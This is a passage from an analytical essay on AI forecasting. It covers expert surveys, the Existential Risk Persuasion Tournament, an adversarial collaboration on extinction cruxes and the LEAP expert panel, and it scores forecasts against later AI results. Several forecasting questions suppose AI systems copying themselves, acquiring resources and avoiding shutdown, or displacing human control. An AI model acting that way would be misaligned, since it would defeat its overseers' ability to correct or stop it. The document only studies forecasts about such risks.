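| Tasks, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The original paper gives 2116, not 2110, for occupations. The 50% date moves from 2047 to 2073 almost entirely because of the pooling. Taking the median has little effect on the 50% date for either question, but it makes the forecast look more confident by moving the 80% dates earlier, since the minority who think automation is centuries away no longer lower the average probability.

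Researchers' answers on whether machines will be able to do all occupations by 2080 or 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, so no average describes the group well for those years. Adamczewski therefore recommends showing the range of the middle half of the answers. For the pooled question, that range is 1% to 60% for 2048 and 25% to 100% for 2103. Earlier charts showed a narrow 95% bootstrap interval around the mean, which a casual reader could mistake for agreement among the researchers.

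The case for pooling rests partly on how people use the results. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found that seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the much later date for occupations. Seven articles is a small sample, but we would expect this pattern if writers choose the more striking number.

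Pooling has drawbacks, though. If the two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the truth may not lie halfway between them. A reader who sees only 2073 also won't know about the contradiction. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement, and has very low confidence that the median is. Printing both dates with their definitions seems safer.

### A mathematical problem solved 28 years early

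The surveys also ask about narrower milestones, and some of these have now happened. One is for AI to solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median estimate in the December 2024 survey was about 2054.

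Twenty-one months later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that thousands of AI agents worked on it in parallel for 88 hours.

Other forecasters were closer but still too slow. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040. On Metaculus, 17 people answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), with a median of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance before 2030. Their median was almost 20 years earlier than the researchers', even though their question was stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Todd, who had argued in 2025 that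 AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which gets a Brier score of 0.86.

The survey question also lacks some of the detail in the Metaculus criteria. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, accused OpenAI of copying an approach he and a colleague had developed, and OpenAI denied having had access to their work. Such a dispute could affect how a question is resolved if it requires the AI to work independently. The survey's wording is looser because it includes "such as", so the solution of a less famous problem might have satisfied it before September.

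Researchers whose 50% date was 2054 may still have given some probability to a solution by 2026, and their forecast should be judged by that probability. Suppose it was 4%, and that someone who thinks researchers habitually underestimate AI would have said 20%. The event is then five times as likely on the second view, so a reader who began with even odds between the two views should now favour the second by five to one. That is a substantial shift from a single event, though it doesn't prove the second view.

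The miss would be weaker evidence if people picked this milestone because the miss was so large. If 40 milestones each have a 4% chance of arriving very early, one or two should do so even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Scoring every milestone in the survey would avoid this selection effect, and some of the forecast dates are only a few years away. In 2023, for instance, researchers gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028.

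Some evidence suggests that the miss was not a fluke. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what happened and found that most had also underestimated progress on benchmarks. In October, OpenAI announced solutions to a large batch of other open problems. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) quotes mathematicians' responses. Tim Santens had thought one of the results "complete science fiction", and Roman Sauer was stunned to find one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two unrelated problems. But these surprises all came from the sudden strength of one company's models, so they don't count as a hundred separate forecasting failures.

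Recording the predicted date also makes it harder to pretend afterwards that the result was expected. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium problem. Aaronson complains that people now say "of course" AI can do such things and move on to the next thing it can't do.

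The miss is weaker evidence about the 2042 date for HLMI. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a proof can be checked without waiting for real-world results, while HLMI covers every task, including physical ones. A researcher's forecasts for mathematics and HLMI may also not be closely connected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the next year's results about as well as people who expected it later. A researcher who doubts that tests reveal much about the rest of human work could have expected rapid gains on tests, been right about Navier–Stokes, and still answered 2060 for HLMI.

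## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its follow-up

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded people for accurate forecasts and for reasons that persuaded others. By contrast, AI Impacts pays respondents the same whether or not they turn out to be right, and they never hear each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose members include Tetlock, organised the tournament to find out whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether accuracy on near-term questions is correlated with any particular view of the distant future.

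The 169 participants were superforecasters (probably 89) and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers (probably 80). Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but it also shows 88 superforecasters answering a question about AI.

Over four stages, participants forecast alone, then debated within their own group, and then debated in mixed teams. They could revise their individual forecasts throughout. Each team wrote up its members' main arguments. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

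### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can score

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) give slow feedback as one reason why ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk. It is easy to reward accuracy on a question that resolves in two years, but a forecast for 2100 will go unscored for most of the forecaster's life, and no one would be alive to be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction.

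For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who predicted the others' answers best scored highest. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* adds that most of the money rewarded things other than predicting extinction, including persuasive arguments and correct forecasts of smaller events that might come first, such as a limited nuclear exchange.

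Reciprocal scoring assumes that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts also tend to be right. In the tournament, those with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people), well below the medians for the full groups. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. High scores may therefore reflect familiarity with superforecasters more than insight into AI.

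### Eight times the risk

The table shows the median forecasts for AI from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. "Catastrophe" means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
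| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |

The experts' estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups also disagreed about nuclear war and pandemics, but the gap in percentage points was largest for AI.

Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only a little of this gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 if AGI exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. This reduced the ratio between the two groups' medians from about nine to six. The starting figures differ from those in the table because not everyone answered the survey.

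The groups disagreed much less about how to allocate resources. Both gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 extra researchers, among the threats.

Four months of debate hardly changed anyone's mind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less puzzling if they were looking for support for their existing beliefs on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They support the second explanation by noting that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried others were. The difference between long-term and short-term forecasts is also consistent with careful reasoning, since someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s would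 give unremarkable forecasts for 2024.

Some participants gave more mundane reasons in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the question. Another doubted that comment threads could change minds on such complicated subjects, and a third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

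The comments also point out that the two groups differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk, so their 3% estimate may not be typical of people who know as much about AI.

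Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had thought about the subject before. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousand times smaller could change an estimate by a factor of a thousand. It would therefore be unwise to rely on even the order of magnitude of a figure like the superforecasters' 0.0001%.

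### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how the two groups did. Both had expected much slower progress in AI than occurred. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the results that AI achieved.

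| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters' median date for this was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. The superforecasters had put the probability of it happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%. These forecasts get Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

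The experts were also wrong, but by less. As with the Navier–Stokes forecast, the ratio of the two groups' probabilities shows how strongly each result favours the experts' view of AI progress. The four ratios are between 2.2 and 3.7. Their product is about 65, but multiplying them wrongly assumes that the results were independent, when the same improvement in language models led to all four. If they amount to a single surprise, the odds are only between about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

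Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more than the superforecasters. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts had also expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did, but there it made their forecasts more accurate.

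Across all 38 questions, the groups of participants were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to assume that current trends would continue. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours simple rules. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have been slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but there was no evidence that they beat extrapolating the trend.

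### Does near-term accuracy favour either side?

The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This result does not support the argument that the experts' 3% deserves more trust than the superforecasters' 0.38% because the experts were less wrong about AI.

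This result doesn't support the superforecasters' lower estimates either, and it doesn't prove that short-term skill is useless in the long term. A score based on 38 questions, many of them easy, is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pushes any correlation towards zero. The score also combines AI questions with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Even a strong correlation would have shown only that more accurate people tend to give higher or lower estimates, not that those estimates are right.

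The surprises in AI do bear on how soon AGI might arrive, which is one part of the argument. A superforecaster who now considers AGI by 2070 almost certain should raise their estimate of extinction risk, but according to the survey after the tournament, the typical superforecaster would raise it to only about 1%, well below the experts' original 3%. The increase might be somewhat larger if AGI arrives in the 2030s, because there would be more time for things to go wrong before 2100.

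More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The result would be evidence about which group was more accurate on timelines, but much weaker evidence about whether AGI leads to extinction.

### Twenty-two people look for cruxes

The tournament's organisers had chosen the questions themselves, and the two groups often agreed on the near-term questions about AI but disagreed about extinction. The institute therefore ran a second project in April and May 2023, in which participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their beliefs about the long-term risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024.

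The project was an adversarial collaboration, a kind of study in which opponents work together, often under neutral moderators. They have to describe each other's positions fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would shift each side's views.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics" from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 people in the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and the team expected them to put the chance above 10%. Because the team picked participants for their disagreement, the groups' medians don't estimate what experts or superforecasters in general believe.

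The recruitment also involved a possible conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, funded the project. Its staff recommended or approved members of the concerned group but had no comparable role in choosing the sceptics. They also suggested some of the sceptics' background reading. The staff's involvement may have been the best way to ensure that the sceptics heard the strongest case for concern, which some critics thought the tournament had failed to do.

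For eight weeks, the participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs by video every two weeks. In each call, a sceptic and a concerned participant summarised each other's views and tried to identify cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

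Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups stayed so far apart. In a final survey, each group listed the best arguments for both positions, and its account of the other group's case closely matched that group's own. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and people can repeat an argument without fully appreciating its strength.

Other adversarial collaborations have had somewhat more success. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars in such projects can often run a study together and look at the result, whereas the 22 participants could only argue about events that hadn't happened yet.

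### What a crux is worth

The participants and moderators proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The team turned the best of them into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and chose four for forecasts of about an hour. Nearly all the questions would resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it did. The team calculated the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

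Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the method with a participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that, by 2030, AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and that the risk would then be 28%. Her overall estimate has to be the weighted average of the two cases, so the risk if AI doesn't show these abilities is

(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28)/0.65 = 15.7%.

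Learning the answer would therefore either raise her estimate by 8 points or lower it by 4.3. The average size of the change is 0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 = 5.6 points. An event scores low on this measure if it would change her estimate a lot but almost certainly won't happen, or if it is likely but would barely change her estimate.

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing the two groups, because going from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles a sceptic's estimate but looks like nothing. The team used logarithms instead. Its published figures match a standard measure of uncertainty called entropy, which for a probability *p* is

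*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

Entropy is zero when *p* is 0 or 1, because nothing is left to learn, and highest when *p* is 0.5. The value of a crux is how much a participant expects its answer to reduce the entropy.

| Situation | Risk of catastrophe | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 20% | 0.500 |
| AI shows the abilities (35% chance) | 28% | 0.593 |
| AI doesn't show them (65% chance) | 15.7% | 0.435 |

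The expected entropy afterwards is 0.35 × 0.593 + 0.65 × 0.435 = 0.490, a reduction of about 0.0104. Certainty about whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all 0.500, so this crux achieves about 2.1% of the maximum possible reduction. That is about as good as some of the concerned group's best questions. The median value of each participant's own best question was 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

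### How much of the gap would close?

A question can be informative to one side without bringing the two sides together. The team therefore calculated a second measure, which compares their present disagreement with the disagreement they should expect after learning the answer. Here is an invented example in percentage points:

| | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the event happens | 40% | 4% | – |
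| Risk now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| Risk if it happens | 40% | 13% | 27 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 15% | 0.5% | 14.5 points |

If the event happens, both become more worried and the gap between them widens slightly. If it doesn't, the concerned person becomes much less worried and the gap shrinks. The concerned person expects an average gap of 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 14.5 = 19.5 points, and the sceptic expects 15, so both expect to disagree less.

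The real cruxes were far weaker. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of participants on this question, learning the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

Arithmetic explains part of this. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to later raising that estimate to 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Any single near-term question must therefore leave most sceptics' estimates roughly unchanged, unless something happens that they consider very unlikely. Much can also change between 2030 and 2100, and the participants may have missed the best questions.

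Knowing the answers to several questions might close more of the gap, but the team didn't ask for forecasts that assumed more than one event. The 5% figures can't be added up because many of the events would tend to happen together.

The most informative questions for the concerned group were often about alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and AI that visibly sought power. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether people they respected would change their minds. For example, the median sceptic's estimate would be 1% if superforecasters as a group became more worried by 2030, compared with 0.02% if they didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a change of mind among trusted peers would signal important new evidence. But this question doesn't identify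 the evidence, so it is of little use to anyone deciding what to study.

Several popular topics mattered very little. Faster economic growth in the United States by 2030 and compulsory government testing of AI models had no informational value for the median person in either group. Whether AI would solve new mathematical problems had almost no value either. The median concerned participant put the risk of extinction at 20% if AI solved them and about 24% if it didn't, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12% and 0.10%. By these answers, even the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 would be weak evidence about extinction risk.

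### What they really disagreed about

Both groups expected very capable AI by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would by then outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The median date given for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities and that a long tail of tasks would still need people. They also thought that killing everyone would be very difficult, that AI might have no reason to try, and that society would respond to the danger in time.

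These differences reflected two starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group noted that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, and inferred that a more intelligent newcomer endangers the species already there. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. No question resolving by 2030 seems likely to settle how far to trust such arguments.

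The groups' forecasts were much closer on a broader question, which asked whether AI would cause at least one of three outcomes in the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance and the median concerned participant 40%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the concerned group concentrated its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years.

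The broader question changed both the period and the outcomes, so its results don't reveal how much each change narrowed the gap. As a partial check, participants also forecast the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within any five-year period before 2100, and the medians were still 1% and 32%. Counting mass death as well as near-total extinction therefore did little to narrow the gap in forecasts for this century. The longer period probably mattered more, though including low well-being may also have contributed.

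The wording about displacement is also ambiguous. One reader asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people chose to follow AI advisers that faithfully served their interests. Participants could have given different dates partly because they pictured different futures.

### Building questions from interviews

Participants in the adversarial collaboration had to invent cruxes while arguing with each other. For a separate project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) held structured interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters to try to get better questions. They asked for events that would change the interviewees' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and then for further events that would matter if the first ones happened. A conditional tree is a diagram of these branching events with a probability at each step.

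The team turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions and compared 13 of them with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two forecasting platforms. Eight superforecasters judged how much learning the answer to each question would change their views. By this measure, nine of the 13 new questions were more informative than any of the ten from the platforms. Among questions resolving in 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 40.

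One of the best questions was whether AI would take certain basic freedoms away from many people by 2030. Any of five events would count, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Knowing the answer was worth 3.55% as much as perfect knowledge, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. The thresholds make a vague fear about loss of control specific enough to resolve as a forecasting question.

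The panel had only eight people, all relatively sceptical about AI risk, so worried experts might produce a different ranking. The panellists also made difficult conditional forecasts quickly. The platform questions used for comparison were fairly easy to beat, because people choose them out of interest rather than for what the answers imply about extinction. The results are a good reason to ask experts what would change their minds before writing questions, but not to trust the figure of nine. The full procedure is also expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that each produce only one or two questions.

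### Keeping a record of disagreement

The 22 final estimates average about 12%, a figure that nobody in the sceptical group came near. Rosenberg and colleagues' report goes beyond an average and includes most of what a reader needs to understand the dispute. The table shows part of this information, using the METR question as the crux. The figures in the last three rows are medians from different people, so they don't fit together exactly.

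| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Final median risk | 0.12% | 20% |
| Final range | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Chance that evaluators find the dangerous abilities | 1% | 25% |
| Risk if they do | 1% | 25% |
| Risk if they don't | 0.10% | 22.8% |

The ranges are necessary because members of each group disagreed with one another. The highest sceptical estimate was 20,000 times the lowest, while the two groups' medians differed by a factor of less than 200. In percentage points, the concerned participants differed most, with 53 points between their highest and lowest estimates.

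A record should also include the reasons for each estimate and revision. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six gave a reason other than the sceptics' arguments. They said that governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of the three had come down from 60% to 30%. Having each side summarise the other's case also lets readers check whether the two sides are answering each other.

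The conditional forecasts show what would change people's minds. They should include unlikely events, even though these count for little in the value-of-information measure. For example, the sceptics gave a 0.25% chance that a pair of AI disasters with large and growing death tolls would happen by 2030. But the median sceptic put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1.3% if those disasters happened, 13 times the risk if they didn't.

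Such answers are rough. In quick forecasts, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% after escalating disasters of this kind, but in the longer forecasts the figure was 17%, lower than if no disasters happened. People who thought for longer may have expected the disasters to provoke a strong response, or the questions may have differed in some detail. Most of the cruxes resolve in 2030, when the institute can compare participants' predicted revisions with their actual ones.

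## A standing panel of AI experts: LEAP

A standing panel lets researchers see how people revise their forecasts without waiting until 2030. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked the same group of people five or six questions about AI roughly once a month, in a project called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). By July 2026 it had completed ten of these surveys, which it calls waves. It plans to continue for at least three years and to repeat some questions annually to track how individuals change their minds.

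### Who answers

According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three waves: 119 AI policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The institute looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and staff at well-known think tanks. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

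LEAP pays experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year of surveys, and gives prizes for accurate forecasts and good written reasons. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90.

Twenty of the industry panelists work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. They have a stake in many of the answers and may know about unreleased models. Several panelists skip questions on which they have inside information, which makes it less likely that access is mistaken for good judgment. The institute also publishes separate results for each professional group, so readers can check whether company employees lean in a particular direction, which the 2025 Delphi study did not allow.

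About 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists took part. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of the respondents but 14% of the original invitation list, while employees of top AI companies made up 8% instead of 18%. The institute corrects for these differences with raking, a method from opinion polling that adjusts each person's weight until the panel matches the original list on age, experience, employer and other traits. The weights had little effect on the experts' forecasts, with a median change of zero and a maximum of 0.38 standard deviations. But they can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as enthusiasm for the subject.

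Panelists' yes-or-no forecasts get Brier scores. For most numerical questions, panelists give three values, which they think the truth has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance, respectively, of falling below. If *q* is one of these values, *a* is the chance that goes with it and *x* is the outcome, the penalty is

*a*(*x* − *q*) if the outcome is above *q*, and (1 − *a*)(*q* − *x*) if it is below.

Suppose a panelist's 25% value is 9. The penalty is 0.25 × 4 = 1 point if the outcome is 13, and 0.75 × 4 = 3 points if it is 5. Raising this value slightly increases the penalty by 0.75 of the change if the outcome is below it, and reduces the penalty by 0.25 of the change if the outcome is above it. These effects balance on average when the outcome has a 25% chance of being below the value, so panelists get the best expected score by giving the value they believe.

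### Disagreement and uncertainty

A wide spread of forecasts can mean that experts disagree with one another or that each of them is unsure. LEAP's published results separate the two. For example, the experts' median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030. A quarter of the experts gave central forecasts of 9% or less, and a quarter gave 30% or more, which shows how much they disagreed. Individual uncertainty was about as large. Each expert also gave a 25th and a 75th percentile, and the medians of these across experts were 9% and 28%.

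The institute also fits a curve to each expert's three values and averages the curves, much as Cooke does. The variance of the combined curve has two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means.

If one expert expects 10 and another expects 30, each with a standard deviation of 10, uncertainty and disagreement each contribute 100 to the variance, or half of the total. In LEAP, across all the questions where experts gave ranges, their own uncertainty made up 49% of the variance and disagreement 51%. Among the public, uncertainty made up only 37%.

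LEAP's four professional groups barely differed in their forecasts, despite economists' reputation for doubting AI and company employees' reputation for believing in it. The institute compared every pair of groups on 68 forecasts, and 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is hard to interpret because the same people made all 68 forecasts, and the groups are small enough for the tests to miss moderate differences. Still, most of the disagreement is clearly within professions, so a panel of only economists would probably have been almost as divided.

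Superforecasters were indistinguishable from experts on 69% of the forecasts and expected less progress on 26%. Some of the gaps were large. The median expert thought self-driving cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8%. Superforecasters were more optimistic than experts about drugs discovered with AI, forecasting that these would account for 45% of sales from recently approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

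### The same question nine months later

In the first wave, panelists forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a scale that the writer Nate Silver devised to compare technologies. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The scale is roughly logarithmic, so each level represents a much larger effect than the one below. Panelists gave a probability for each level from 5 to 10, and the institute calculated each person's average.

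It repeated the question in April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the changes among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times:

| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Gap between them | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |

Because these are the same people, changes in the panel's membership can't explain the rise. The superforecasters' forecasts moved about twice as far as the experts', which halved the gap. The forecasts of the members of the public who answered twice moved only from 7.18 to 7.25.

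Some forecasts changed more than the averages did, in both directions. Fifteen percent of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level, 11% lowered it by that much, and the other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

A rise of 0.2 is small for a period in which AI did much better on tests than most panelists had expected. The panelists may think test scores are a poor guide to AI's effect on society, or they may be slow to change their minds. One repetition isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but several might be. People who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they should already have made any change they can foresee. If the panel's average keeps rising year after year, the panelists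 are probably reacting too slowly.

### Forecasts beside results

Some of LEAP's near-term forecasts already have results to compare with:

| Quantity | Median expert's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score | 14% in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey |
| 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |

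FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days to solve. The best AI system had solved 19% when the first wave began, and fewer than a quarter of the experts gave a central forecast of a score of 90% or more for 2030. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, reports that the best score reached 40% by the end of that year and 94% nine months later. The median expert had given only a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

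The forecasters' written reasons help explain the miss. One optimist argued that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve and would rise faster as they approached 50%. Many pessimists assumed the same curve but thought the steepest part was over. Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was 32%, higher than most but still far too low. He says he hadn't fully realized that, on such a curve, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

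LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) tests difficult programming. The panel forecast scores on it in November and December 2025, and the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030 was 33%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score before the Forecasting Research Institute had published the forecasts. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and each extra answer adds almost seven points. The experts disagreed with the most optimistic superforecasters, a quarter of whom expected at least 60% by 2030.

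The 80% time horizon, the length of software tasks that a model completes four times out of five, was 1.5 hours when the April 2026 survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast of 3 hours for the end of 2026 and close to the superforecasters' 3.5. The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028.

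The panel's forecasts look better on questions other than benchmarks. Todd says most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Most panelists expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. This error may come partly from the survey question, which gave a starting figure of 2% from an early draft of a study. A later draft implied about 4.1%. If the later figure is right, AI use grew by roughly 40%, whereas panelists had expected it to double.

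These results are a reason for caution about the panel's benchmark forecasts, though the surprises aren't independent of one another, as was also true in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. We also can't tell from them who on the panel has good judgment about 2040. The institute plans to identify the most accurate forecasters and compare their long-range views with everyone else's, as it did after the tournament.

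Precise resolution criteria can also exclude relevant events. In the May and June 2026 wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. The rule is clear, but anyone using the question to track whether governments intervene would miss this suspension.

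### When the panel's opinion settles the question

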